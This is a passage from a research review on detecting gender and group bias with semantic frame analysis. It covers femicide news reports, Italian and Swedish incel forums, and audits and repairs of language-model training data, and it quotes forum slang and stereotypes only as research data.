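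A classifier labelled each noun as referring to a woman, a man or neither, with 97% accuracy. It found about 4.5 nouns referring to men for every one referring to a woman. Klenner and colleagues therefore expected women to fill about 18.5% of the places in any role, and used a binomial test to find verbs for which women's share differed from this by more than chance would explain. For example, "töten" ("kill") had 302 usable cases, so they expected about 56 female killers but found 23.

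For harmful acts of all kinds, the totals were:

| | Woman as target | Man as target |
|---|---|---|
| Man as source | 707 | 1,273 |
| Woman as source | 63 | 221 |

Women are 13% of the sources and 34% of the targets. Only 43 cases involved helpful acts, too few to conclude much from. Klenner and colleagues checked 1,022 cases by hand and found errors in 4.6%.

Those cases are a small and unusual part of the newspaper text. Of the 26,200 uses of "töten", about 21,000 were passive, usually with no source, and 4,100 had a pronoun as the source. Further losses left 302 cases, about 1% of the total.

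Passive sentences still have a target, so the researchers analysed them separately. Women were 213 of the 286 targets of "vergewaltigen" ("rape"). Men were over-represented among the targets of torture and accusation, and women among those of coercion and humiliation.

Two German verbs for killing gave opposite results. Women were 16% of the targets of "töten", significantly fewer than expected, but 22% of the targets of "umbringen", significantly more than expected. A frame count would put both verbs in the Killing frame, where women would be 17% of the victims, close to their share of the nouns. Grouping the verbs gives a fairer picture of who dies in the news but hides a difference in wording that may be interesting.

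*Sentiment Inference and Gender Classification for Gender Profiling*, a follow-up by Klenner covering 2004 to 2022, tested 380 verbs. Men were over-represented as sources and women as targets for 11 verbs, all describing physical violence, including "harass", "rape" and "murder". The reverse was true of only three verbs, "denounce", "incriminate" and "accuse". Among positive verbs, women were over-represented as sources of helping and forgiving, and men of liberating and respecting.

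Klenner doesn't describe a correction for testing so many verbs. Chance alone could produce about 19 imbalances among 380 verbs, but the study found 72 for sources and 43 for targets, so most are probably real. Klenner calls them imbalances rather than biases because the newspapers may be reporting the facts. These articles have no event records to check this against.

### Other reasons for a missing killer

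Grammar explains some of the empty roles. Italian writers can drop the subject of a verb, so a headline can begin "uccide l'ex compagna" ("kills ex-partner"). The parser finds no Killer, although the verb shows that a person did it. Headlines like this probably account for part of the 29% of active mentions without a Killer. In "he was arrested for homicide", the sentence identifies the man even if the parser doesn't connect him with the noun "homicide".

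Headline length is a weaker excuse for using the passive when the killer is mentioned, since "Man murders wife" is shorter than "Woman murdered by husband". Lack of space could explain leaving the killer out altogether. If so, killers should be missing more often from headlines than from the articles below them. Researchers could easily check this, but none of these studies reports the comparison.

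Legal caution is a better reason to avoid writing "husband kills wife" before a conviction, since the husband may be innocent. Minnema, Lai and colleagues paired sentences about the same case that had received different blame scores from readers or from a model trained on readers' ratings. In one pair, the milder headline says that a woman was found dead at home and that her partner is a suspect, while the stronger one says that he has been arrested. The police may simply have arrested him between the two headlines.

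If caution were the main cause, though, active wording should become more common as the facts emerge. The 2022 study found that it became less common. Active verbs made up nearly 40% of the Killing mentions in the first ten days after a femicide, and 12% during a second peak in coverage about a month later. This fits the explanation Remijnse proposes in a 2025 thesis, *Underlying Pragmatic Factors in Linguistic Framing of Events*, that writers describe an event fully while it is news and refer to it briefly once readers know about it. By the time of the trial, for example, they can just write "the murder". In *Variation in framing as a function of temporal reporting distance*, Remijnse, Postma and Vossen also found that articles published soon after an event have a different mix of frames from later ones.

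The Swiss figures suggest that reports of killings in general often leave out the killer. About 80% of the uses of "töten" were passive, and among the passive sentences where the classifier could identify the victim's gender, 84% of the victims were men. The verb also covers deaths in wars and accidents, so these figures aren't a proper baseline for reports of femicide. Minnema and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a baseline too, because they didn't compare femicides with other murders.

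Comparing reports of the same event rules out several of these explanations. If two newspapers report the same confession on the same day, and one writes "man kills wife" while the other writes "family tragedy", the facts, the legal position and what readers already know are the same for both, so the difference comes from the writers or their editors. The RAI records show which killers turned themselves in or killed themselves, so an analyst could limit the comparison to cases where nobody doubts who did it.

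The records also matter for anyone who wants to change the wording. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops on femicide news whose guidelines recommend active sentences such as "he killed his wife". Minnema, Lai and colleagues tried to automate such changes by asking GPT-3 to rewrite sentences to put more responsibility on the killer. One sentence quoted someone who mentioned "two deaths" without giving details. GPT-3 wrote that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner, when he had actually killed his ex-partner and then himself.

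Comparing newspapers won't reveal a habit they all share, such as calling a murder a "family tragedy". Detecting it would require reports of murders that are similar except for who killed whom, such as men who kill their wives and women who kill their husbands. If reports left out the killer equally often in both cases, the omission would be a convention of crime reporting, but if they did so more often when a man had killed his wife, that would be much better evidence that newspapers treat femicide differently.

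## Incel forums: frames in openly misogynistic text

An incel forum is a website for "involuntary celibates", men who build an identity around their failure to find a partner and mostly blame women for it. News reports about femicide rarely insult women, so analysts have to look for bias in what the wording leaves out, but on incel forums the hostility is easy to find. The forums' language is harder to parse, because users write in private slang, joke and quote each other, while frame-semantic parsers were trained mostly on edited prose. Analysing the forums therefore tests whether frames reveal anything a reader couldn't see at a glance, and whether the parsers work on this kind of text.

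### Topics in the Forum of the Ugly

In *Manosphrames*, Gemelli and Minnema (2024) studied Il Forum dei Brutti ("The Forum of the Ugly"), an Italian incel forum. Between November 2020 and October 2021, they manually collected 2,406 comments from 60 threads. They also downloaded one subforum's public threads from 2010 to 2023, a total of 706,086 comments in 32,560 threads. The online abstract gives 300,000 comments, but the paper counts over 700,000. The paper doesn't link the forum with any language model.

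One annotator developed 12 topic labels while reading the smaller set and gave each comment one or two of them. The most common topics were women (863 comments), other users (697) and physical appearance (622). A second annotator labelled 157 comments. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 or 0.59, depending on how much credit partial matches received, so the topics are fairly fuzzy.

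LOME, the parser from the femicide studies, then labelled the frames. To find the frames most typical of each topic, Gemelli and Minnema used a score called FF-ICF:

FF-ICF = frame's share of the topic's labels × log(number of documents / frame's count across all topics)

The logarithm gives higher scores to frames that are rare overall. Suppose a collection has 2,400 comments, and two frames each make up 2% of the labels in the comments about women. A frame with 100 uses in the whole collection scores 0.02 × ln(24) = 0.064, and one with 1,200 uses scores 0.02 × ln(2) = 0.014.

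| Topic | Most typical frames |
|---|---|
| Women | People, Personal_relationship, Desiring |
| Other users | Statement, Awareness, Desirability |
| Physical appearance | Body_parts, Aesthetics, Body_description_holistic |
| The users themselves | Awareness, Calendric_unit, Emotion_directed |
| Incels | Statement, People, Increment |

Much of this is unsurprising, since comments about looks usually mention body parts. Calendric_unit is more informative because it covers words such as "yesterday" and "this morning", which users write when they tell stories about their own lives. Desiring covers what the men want and what they claim women want.

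The score compares each topic only with the other topics in the forum. The Desiring frame is therefore more typical of comments about women than of comments about, say, appearance, but any dating forum might give the same result. Finding what is peculiar to incels would require comparing the forum with ordinary text.

Gemelli and Minnema also tested whether a program could predict the topic labels. They trained simple classifiers on 1,684 comments and compared them with ChatGPT, using the GPT-3.5 model of May 2023:

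| Method | F1 on test comments |
|---|---|
| Classifier using frame counts | 0.35 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.51 |
| Classifier using word counts, with more weight on distinctive words | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT with definitions of the topics | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT with definitions and examples | 0.39 |

The 0.51 is probably a misprint, because the precision and recall beside it give 0.56. Words worked better than frames here, as they did for predicting whom readers would see as blamed in femicide reports. One reason is that "woman" and "man" both evoke the People frame, so frame counts lose the most useful clue to whether a comment is about women.

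### Who chooses and who acts

Roles can restore that distinction. Gemelli and Minnema searched the text of every role in the large set for a few words meaning "woman" or "man". They found 605,000 matches for women and 257,000 for men, and concluded that users explicitly mention women about twice as often. But the men often refer to themselves as "we" or only through a verb ending, and the search misses both. It also misses women whom users call "they". The list of words for women includes two derogatory abbreviations, while the list for men has no slang.

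They then looked at roles in which someone acts. The most common for both sexes was the Agent of Intentionally_act, mainly from the verb "fare" ("do"). The rest of the top five included choosing, giving and perceiving for women, and committing rape, attempting something and moving for men.

The women's list fits the incel belief that women have the power to accept or reject men. One user writes, "It's the woman who chooses, anyway". But choosing is also in the men's top five. The lists rank raw counts, not rates or odds ratios, so they don't show whether women are choosers more often than men are.

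The search also counted a word anywhere inside a role, even if it wasn't the main noun. For example, one user doesn't know "if women are looking for a man to reproduce", and that whole clause fills the Content role of the Awareness frame. The search counts it once for women and once for men.

Nobody has tested LOME on this forum. A quick look at its labels showed that it often put "scopare", a vulgar verb for consensual sex, in the Killing or Rape frame. Gemelli and Minnema removed every use of the verb. They suspect that LOME made this mistake because FrameNet's example texts describe a lot of violence and very little sex. If so, it may have misread other words for sex in the same way, and the high rank of rape among men's actions needs checking by hand.

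### Word lookup on Flashback

Flashback is one of Sweden's most popular discussion forums, and developers have trained language models on it. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, trained Flashback-GPT on a complete, unfiltered copy of the forum. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) describes the corpus behind Sweden's GPT-SW3 models, which includes 33.75 GB of Flashback, about a tenth of its Swedish text. The paper doesn't list the subforums.

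Francis (2025), in *Language of the Swedish Manosphere with Swedish FrameNet*, analysed 12,943 posts from Flashback's subforum on the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist men's communities that includes incels. No list of Swedish manosphere words existed, so Francis started from English lists and dropped the words that never occurred in the posts. To find Swedish terms, Francis compared the posts with 16,565 from the hobby subforum:

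Log ratio = log₂(relative frequency in manosphere posts / relative frequency in hobby posts)

A word that appears 80 times per 100,000 words in the manosphere posts and 10 times per 100,000 in the hobby posts scores log₂(80/10) = 3.

Francis chose 63 distinctive words on subjects that earlier research had called important and grouped them into five themes, including feminism, immigration and power. The paper reports that its findings mostly agree with earlier research, though some of that agreement comes from this choice of words.

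Francis ranked the frames around each term with FF-ICF:

| Term | Prominent frame | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Chad (an attractive man with easy access to sex) | Required_event | What incels "need" to do and Chads don't |
| Autistic people | Receiving | Autistic men or incels as recipients of sex, women or relationships |
| Feminism | Posture | What feminists "stand for" |
| Incel | Cause_motion | "Drawing" conclusions |
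| Power | Possession | Women as owners in 41% of cases, men in 29% |

Feminism and incel have odd frames because the software looks up each word in Swedish FrameNet (Språkbanken Text, *swe-lexical_classes_token-sparv-swefn*, 2017) without analysing the sentence. For example, "stand" can count as a posture even when someone stands for an idea. Språkbanken Text's *Swedish FrameNet 2.0 (SweFN)* covers about 39,000 word senses, and words outside it get no frame.

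The lookup doesn't label roles either. Francis found them by reading the sentences, which should be more reliable than using a parser. However, the paper doesn't report how many frame labels were right or whether a second person checked the roles. It also gives percentages without counts, so the figures of 43% and 57% for killings in posts about autism could come from as few as seven sentences.

### What frames add to a list of slurs

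A list of slurs is cheap and finds much of the worst language on these forums, but plenty of hostile comments don't contain a slur. Muti, Gemelli and colleagues (2025), in *Blue-haired, misandriche, rabiata*, labelled comments about feminists from both forums. In the Italian forum 71.7% were negative, but only 35.1% of the negative comments fell into the category for insults. Others accused feminists of hypocrisy, for example, or of oppressing men while posing as victims. (Muti and colleagues call their categories frames in the media-studies sense, so these aren't FrameNet labels.)

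Frames are most useful for finding sentences that treat people as goods. Gemelli and Minnema cite a study by the linguists Rosalba Nodari and Ilaria Fiorentini, who found that Italian manosphere users mainly discuss relations between men and women as economic transactions. Two invented sentences show how this appears in the labels:

| Sentence | Frame | Role of the women |
|---|---|---|
| Tall men get all the women. | Getting | Theme (the thing obtained) |
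| Kindness won't buy you a girlfriend. | Commerce_buy | Goods |

Neither sentence contains an offensive word. The Goods in Commerce_buy are usually things like books and cars, but an analyst who searches that role for words meaning "woman" will find the second sentence and others that describe paying for a wife in different words.

Francis found a similar pattern by reading. When users described men as owning power, they usually mentioned it along with money and women, as if a man could own all three.

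"Get" and "have" are weaker evidence than "buy", though, because people use them for almost everything. In Francis's data, the Possession frame also covered men who have friends. One user wrote that "lesbians should get daughters", which evokes the Getting frame but doesn't seem to treat the daughters as merchandise. A fair test would count how often men "get" women and women "get" men, then compare the ratio with the one in an ordinary relationship forum, but neither study did this.

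### Slang without a frame

FrameNet has no entry for much of the forums' vocabulary. For example, Italian users write "zerbinare", literally "to doormat", for a man who submits completely to a woman in the hope that she will love him. A parser has to guess a frame for the word or skip it. Gemelli and Minnema also found no frame for hatred, or for descriptions of women as "unstable" and "moody".

A parser that misses slang can also produce a false trend. Among roles that mention women, the share in which someone judges a woman's looks (the Entity in Aesthetics) fell from 2.5% in 2011 to 0.9% in 2021. For men it fell from 3.1% in 2013 to 1.0%. Users may have replaced words like "beautiful" with slang or scores out of ten that the parser doesn't recognise. Or they may have lost interest in looks, though that would be surprising in a forum for people who consider themselves ugly.

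Defining slang for a model only sometimes helps it detect misogyny. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, gave a small Llama model dictionary entries for slang, including incel slang. The share of misogynistic text it detected rose from 89.1% to 91.6% on Italian Facebook comments but fell from 96.6% to 80.6% on English posts. Every text in the test was misogynistic, so the results don't measure false alarms.

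In one English post, the model first took "roasties", a derogatory incel word for women, to mean something women wear, but it corrected this when given the definition. Another post mocked the idea that a woman could be "forever alone". Even with the definition, the model misread the joke as a comment on promiscuity.

The more thorough solution is to write new frames for a subject, as researchers in Brazil have done for healthcare and violence. *Evaluating FrameNet-Based Semantic Modeling for Gender-Based Violence Detection in Clinical Records* (2026) applies this approach to medical records. Forum slang changes much faster than medical vocabulary, so frames for incel forums would need frequent updates.

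### Irony and quoted views

A frame label records what a sentence describes, whether or not the writer believes it. All three of these sentences evoke Possession, with women as the Owner and power as the thing owned:

| Sentence | Does the writer think women have the power? |
|---|---|
| "Women have all the power." (invented) | Yes |
| "I don't understand why flashbackers think women have the power to decide" (from Flashback, shortened) | Apparently not |
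| "Poor women, they have no power at all." (invented, sarcastic) | Yes |

Francis uses the Flashback sentence to illustrate the finding that users see women as the owners of power. The writer is complaining about that belief, so at best the sentence is evidence that other users hold it. Another of Francis's examples says that anti-feminist men want women to stay at home and stand in the kitchen, and its tone suggests that the writer disapproves. A count would put the sarcastic sentence in the correct column, but only because the label doesn't reflect either the "no" or the sarcasm.

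Such cases may be common. In Muti and colleagues' Flashback sample, 51% of the comments that mentioned feminists were negative, and the rest were neutral or positive. One annotator labelled only 300 comments, but the result is still a good reason not to treat every sentence on a hostile forum as hostile.

Frame roles can identify some of the views that a writer reports. In "you cannot say that no girl will ever be with you", the claim about girls fills the Message role of the Statement frame. Gemelli and Minnema found about 13,500 mentions of women in that role, and an analyst could count these separately. Someone would still have to read them to judge the writer's attitude, because a writer may endorse the claim in "everyone says that women choose" but mock it in "he says that women choose".

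Irony gives a parser even fewer cues. Crescenzi and colleagues' model at first interpreted a sarcastic comment about "female superiority" as a neutral statement about women's autonomy, and it recovered the ironic meaning only when they gave it a relevant passage from feminist literature. Muti and colleagues included sarcasm among their categories, but they left out the detailed results because the models they tried predicted the categories so badly, with F1 below 0.2. Newer models would probably do better, though people find the task hard too. The two English annotators' label sets overlapped by only 0.26 on average, where 1 means identical sets.

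A simpler problem is that quoting duplicates posts. Flashback shows replies in a single sequence, so users often quote the post they are answering. If twenty people object to a claim about women and each quotes it, the claim appears 21 times. Neither forum study describes removing quoted posts. Norlund and Stenbom kept them in Flashback-GPT's training text because a reply makes little sense without the post it answers. An analyst studying what Flashback's users believe should therefore remove the copies, but one studying what the model learned from should count all 21.

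## Web text and other data that train language models

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from web pages. Nobody seems to have published a study using a FrameNet parser on a web-based pretraining corpus or on instruction-tuning data, the examples from which a model later learns how to answer requests. Researchers have mostly audited this data by counting words or running a classifier on whole sentences.

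*Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) comes closest to a count of roles. It measured whether particular actions are associated with men or with women in ukWaC, a corpus of British web pages, and in a collection of tweets, both older than today's language models. Of 49,754 verb phrases, it assigned a gender bias to 47% in the web pages and 43% in the tweets. The two sources shared none of their ten most masculine phrases and none of their ten most feminine, so a skew found in one part of the web may not appear in another. Phrases with "do" looked strongly masculine in the web pages, presumably because writers used "he" for people in general. A frame count that treats every "he" as a man would have the same problem.

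### The cost of a billion sentences

Cost is one likely reason for the gap. Chanin's parser runs its language model once per sentence and twice more for each trigger, so a sentence with five triggers needs eleven runs. Developers seldom publish a parser's speed, so the table is based on an assumed speed of ten sentences a second on one graphics processor, with an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The last row is for C4, a web corpus of 356 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per sentence.

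| Text | Sentences | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 million | 28 hours | $56 |
| Large part of a corpus | 1 billion | 28,000 hours | $56,000 |
| All of C4 | 18 billion | 490,000 hours | $990,000 |

A parser ten times faster would cost a tenth as much to run. Even at these prices, a company that trains language models could afford to parse a billion sentences, though most university researchers could not.

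Few questions need that many sentences. Suppose a random sample of a million sentences contains 1,000 clauses with a woman as Killer or Victim and 2,000 with a man, and that women are the Victim in 80% of their clauses and men in 30%, as in the invented corpus used earlier. The odds ratio is again 9.3, with a 95% interval from 7.8 to 11.2. Parsing a billion sentences would narrow the interval to between 9.28 and 9.39, at a thousand times the cost. The extra precision doesn't help if a third of the role labels are wrong, so the money would be better spent paying people to check the labels.

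Random samples work badly for small groups. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, counted 16,725 words for Christians but only 377 for Buddhists in Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens. Searching for words takes little compute, so an analyst can search the whole corpus for a group and parse only the sentences that mention it. Phan-Tat and colleagues similarly parsed only sentences that contained one of their target words when they studied changes in meaning.

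They also ran into two problems that would matter more in a larger corpus. First, the larger version of the parser failed on 2.1% of ordinary sentences, so they used the smaller version for those. At that rate, it would fail on 21 million of a billion sentences. If it fails more often on slang, the analysis would under-count the people whom users discuss in slang. Second, the parser returns the text of each role without its position in the sentence. If a sentence mentions two men and the parser returns "the man" as the Victim, the analyst may not know which of them died.

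### Pronouns and topics in C4

C4 is a cleaned version of the English part of Common Crawl. Google built it to train T5, the language model inside Chanin's parser. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues used C4 to demonstrate a plan for auditing unlabelled data. The plan covers who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated.

Researchers counted pronouns in C4 to find out who appears in it, and found about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They gave no figure for non-binary people because they had no reliable way to tell singular "they" from plural "they".

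These can't be all the pronouns in C4, because they amount to only one per 2,700 tokens, whereas Görge and colleagues found about one gendered word per 60 tokens in Small Heap. The count may be low because Díaz and colleagues kept only the 20 most distinctive words of each document, and pronouns are rarely distinctive. The ratio of male to female pronouns could still be about right, but this method would miss a document that mentions a woman once in passing.

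For the third question, a classifier assigned topics to the documents. Books and history were among the top topics for both "woman" and "man". The top three included entertainment for "woman" and religion for "man". The words most associated with "elderly" included "dementia", "frail" and "Alzheimer", and those for "ageing" included "wrinkles" and "collagen". Medical literature was the leading topic for both age terms.

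Díaz and colleagues call these analyses toy demonstrations and don't describe the classifiers, so the figures are only a rough guide to C4. The method also links people with topics and words but leaves out what the people do. It would count an article about an elderly doctor who treats dementia the same way as one about an elderly patient who has it, although a parser could label the doctor as the Healer and the patient as the Patient.

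### Regard in Common Crawl

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether each sentence puts a group in a good or bad light. They searched over 3 million English documents from Common Crawl for 97 keywords, such as "Asian", "Muslim", "deaf" and "rural", and used up to 100,000 sentences for each keyword.

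Many keywords have other meanings, as in "Asian cuisine" or "blind date". To filter these out, the researchers had Mixtral, an open language model, label about a thousand sentences per keyword, then trained a much smaller, faster model to copy its labels. The two models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.59. On a few keywords that people also labelled, agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, both among people and between people and the models. The small model is therefore about as good as a person at this task, which people find fairly hard.

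A second small model classified the regard for the person or group as positive, neutral or negative. Its F1 was 0.91 overall and 0.82 when each class counted equally. Mixtral models also supplied the answers counted as correct in the test, so these scores show that the small model copies Mixtral well, but not whether readers would agree with either.

To find the words that go with each group, Udagawa and colleagues combined two ratios:

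Frequency ratio = share of the group's sentences that contain the word / average share across groups

Regard ratio = share of sentences with both word and group that have a given regard / one third

Score = the smaller of the two ratios

In an invented example, "terrorist" occurs in 0.3% of sentences about Arabs and in 0.1% of sentences about the average group, so the frequency ratio is 3. If 80% of the sentences with both words have negative regard, the regard ratio and the score are both 2.4. A word scores highly only if both ratios are high. This lowers the scores of names such as "Palestinian" that often occur near "Arab" but are weak evidence of how writers regard Arabs.

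The lists included many more familiar stereotypes when the score combined regard with frequency. For 53 nationalities, the researchers compared the top 500 words with SeeGULL, a collection of known stereotypes. The combined score recovered 47% of the negative stereotypes and 25% of the positive ones, while frequency alone recovered 25% and 16%.

Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had by far the highest share of negative sentences, over 20%. This is probably because writers seldom call anyone white unless race matters to the story, and those stories are often about racism. Dislike of white people among English-speaking web users is a less likely explanation. The words most typical of neutral sentences about white people included "weighs", "pounds" and "inches", which seem to come from police descriptions.

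The results for "black" show why roles would help. Words linked with negative regard included "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "misconduct". Many of these sentences probably report police officers killing Black people. Mixtral's instructions defined negative regard by things such as bad character, lack of ability or committing a crime, none of which fits a victim. Either the classifier treated some victims as if the sentence disparaged them, or the sentences were about suspects. Counting how often Black people appear as Victims and as Killers could help show which explanation is right, which the word lists can't do.

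Udagawa and colleagues also tried to repair the data by randomly deleting negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. This meant deleting about 96% of the negative sentences about white people. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its earlier level, and that of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46%. But the method also deletes accurate reports. It could, for example, remove a sentence about three white men who made racist comments while they assaulted someone. The researchers didn't train a model on the remaining data because of the cost, so nobody knows whether such a model would be fairer or just have less information about racism.

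### Sentences that generalise about a group

A frame parser would put "Women can't drive in the rain" and "She can't drive in the rain" in the same frame, with a female Driver in both. Only the first sentence is a claim about women in general. Two methods are designed to find such claims directly.

Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, started from pairs of a group and a trait, such as "French" and "rude", and collected more than 50,000 sentences containing both halves of a pair. The sentences came from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, and were in nine languages. Three people judged each sentence:

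| Type | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Promotes a generalisation | "as French they must be rude" |
| Mentions a generalisation | "people think the French are very rude" |
| Doesn't generalise | "My French friends think I am rude" |

On average, only 5.9% of the sentences generalised, ranging from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali. In English the share was 7.7%, and about four fifths of those sentences promoted the generalisation. The share was only slightly higher for pairs that people had recognised as stereotypes (6.5%) than for other pairs (4.8%). Counting every sentence that contains both "French" and "rude" as stereotyping will therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The share also varied a lot between groups, so dividing every count by the same number wouldn't correct the error.

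This is a serious objection to using word counts to measure what writers claim, but it matters less for what a model learns. A model trained on thousands of stories about rude French waiters may learn to associate French people with rudeness, even if no sentence generalises about them.

The judges agreed very well in English (0.87, where 0 is chance) but only moderately in Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian (0.44 to 0.48). Classifiers trained on the sentences averaged about 58% precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would give about 6%, so the classifiers had learned a good deal but are too unreliable to clean a corpus without human supervision. For Bengali, average precision was below 18%. The method also misses generalisations that span two sentences, such as "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

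Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, measured how strongly a sentence stereotypes. They based their scheme on research by Camiel Beukeboom and Christian Burgers into how people pass on stereotypes in conversation. A language model answers a series of questions about each sentence, including these:

- Does it refer to a whole group, part of a group or one person?
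- Does it name the group with a noun ("Asians") or in another way ("he is black")?
- Is the word for the group itself insulting or flattering?
- Does it describe a lasting trait or behaviour on one occasion?
- Is the wording abstract ("she is aggressive") or concrete ("she kicks him")?
- Does it give a reason for the behaviour?

The last three come close to frame analysis. "She kicks him" describes an event with an agent and a patient, while "she is aggressive" generalizes from such events to her character.

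Two people labelled 100 stereotyped sentences about race or gender from CrowS-Pairs, a collection written by crowd workers. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96). Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers as they did 81% of the time, and GPT-4 83%. Both models described the word for the group better than the behaviour. The models often judged whether the group's name was insulting by the tone of the whole sentence.

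The researchers then fitted a formula that turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, using earlier human rankings of the same sentences as the target. On 483 new sentences, the score differed from the human ranking by 0.07 on average, but most of the scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes a small difference easier to achieve. The score also doesn't reflect how bad the content is. A sentence saying that Black people are never scared to move and one saying that they will steal anything both scored 0.629, while the human rankings gave them 0.430 and 0.680.

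Görge and colleagues say that the method is too slow for large amounts of training text, most of which doesn't mention any group. CrowS-Pairs also represents training text poorly, because its sentences were written to express stereotypes.

### Stereotypes in data that models write

Developers increasingly use language models to write training examples. If these models repeat the stereotypes they learned, the next model trained on their examples will learn those stereotypes too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

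The standard collection, SNLI, dates from 2015, and Google's FLAN collection for instruction tuning includes it. Its makers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then used pointwise mutual information to find the words that went most closely with "woman" and "man" in the new captions, leaving out any word that the original caption already contained. The table shows some of the top ten that were statistically significant:

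| Writer | Typical of "woman" | Typical of "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | mascara, makeup, knitting | none in the top ten |
| GPT-4 | oven, baking, dress | shaving, mowing, suit |
| Llama 2 | makeup, mirror, knitting | shaving, basketball, golf |
| Mistral | cradling, baby, flower | diving, swinging |

The models' stereotypes closely resemble the crowd workers'. Shaving is a poor example of a stereotype because men do shave their faces more often, but no similar fact explains the oven example.

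The false captions are more revealing, because they have to describe something that the people in the photograph are *not* doing. When the original caption mentioned women, GPT-4's false captions tended to mention suits, meetings and business, and Llama's mentioned football. A model trained on these examples could learn that business meetings are unlikely when a caption mentions women. There were exceptions, such as Llama and Mistral both associating "woman" with "scientist" in captions that had to be true.

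There was no clear pattern for race or age. The models mentioned race much less often than the crowd workers did, which left little to measure. The models are old and all wrote from a single prompt, so newer ones could do better or worse.

As in most of these audits, the measure ignores semantic roles. Parsing captions this short would take little compute and would probably be quite accurate, so natural language inference data would be a good place to try frame analysis on training text.

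### From the data to the model

The best-known evidence that a model can exaggerate a skew in its training data comes from photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, used imSitu, a collection of images that people had labelled with verbs and roles adapted from FrameNet. The agent was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking and a woman in the rest. The trained model labelled the agent as a man in only 16% of the cooking images it was given. If the cook is hard to make out and a kitchen makes a woman more likely, "woman" is the safer guess, and repeating that guess across many images produces a bigger skew than the one in the data. Zhao and colleagues then constrained the model's predictions so that the proportions of men and women stayed close to those in the training data. This reduced the amplification in roles by about 40% and barely reduced accuracy.

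Preethi Seshadri and colleagues reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation in its training data considerably, but mostly because the comparison was unequal. Training captions often stated the person's gender, while the researchers' prompts didn't. When they compared the output with training examples whose captions were more like the prompts, the amplification shrank drastically.

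Anyone who compares frame counts with a chatbot's stories can make the same mistake. A fair test would take sentences from the training text, cut them off before the Victim or the Killer, and check whether the model fills the role with a woman more often than the original writers did.

### Fine-tuning on repaired text

Görge and colleagues tested in December 2025 whether repairing text makes a model less biased. Small Heap, the corpus they repaired, mixes web pages, news and English Wikipedia to resemble the data behind GPT-3. They measured its imbalance by how far each group's share of the mentions is from an equal share:

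Imbalance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share − equal share|

Small Heap has 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, so 71.6% of these words are male and the imbalance score is 0.216, where 0 means balanced.

The first repair was to delete strong stereotypes. One language model flagged possible stereotypes, and another scored them with a revised version of the linguistic indicators. This removed 13,452 of the 509,658 sentences with gendered words. The two steps together correctly classified 80% of 134 human-labelled sentences from Small Heap, compared with 93% of much simpler sentences from a benchmark, and false alarms were common.

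The second repair was to swap words, so that "He is a software developer" became "She is a software developer". A simple version swapped at random. A more careful version skipped sentences about politics or history and had a language model check whether the new sentence made sense. A person then judged 100 decisions by each:

| Group and method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
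|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple | 189,667 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 80,279 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Religion, simple | 6,124 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 1,216 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

Swapping gender words works acceptably because most sentences with "he" would make as much sense with "she". But writers rarely mention religion unless it matters, so replacing "Christian" with "Hindu" usually produces a sentence that is false or makes no sense.

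Equal numbers don't produce equal roles, either. Take the invented Killing clauses again, with 80 female Victims, 20 female Killers, 60 male Victims and 140 male Killers. Turning a random quarter of the men into women gives 150 of each, and the imbalance falls to 0:

| Invented counts after swapping | Victim | Killer |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 95 | 55 |
| Men | 45 | 105 |

The odds of being the Victim are still four times as high for women as for men. To remove this skew, the analyst would have to choose which sentences to swap based on the roles in them, which requires a parser.

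### Results on three models

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the text repaired for gender: Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They also fine-tuned each model on similar text without the repairs. Many earlier studies had compared the model fine-tuned on repaired text only with the original model, so they couldn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of fine-tuning on any text.

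The table gives the results for the largest model, using the careful swaps. The first four tests measure bias, and HellaSwag measures how often the model picks the sensible ending to a description.

| Test | Ideal | Original model | Unrepaired text | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
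| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.546 |

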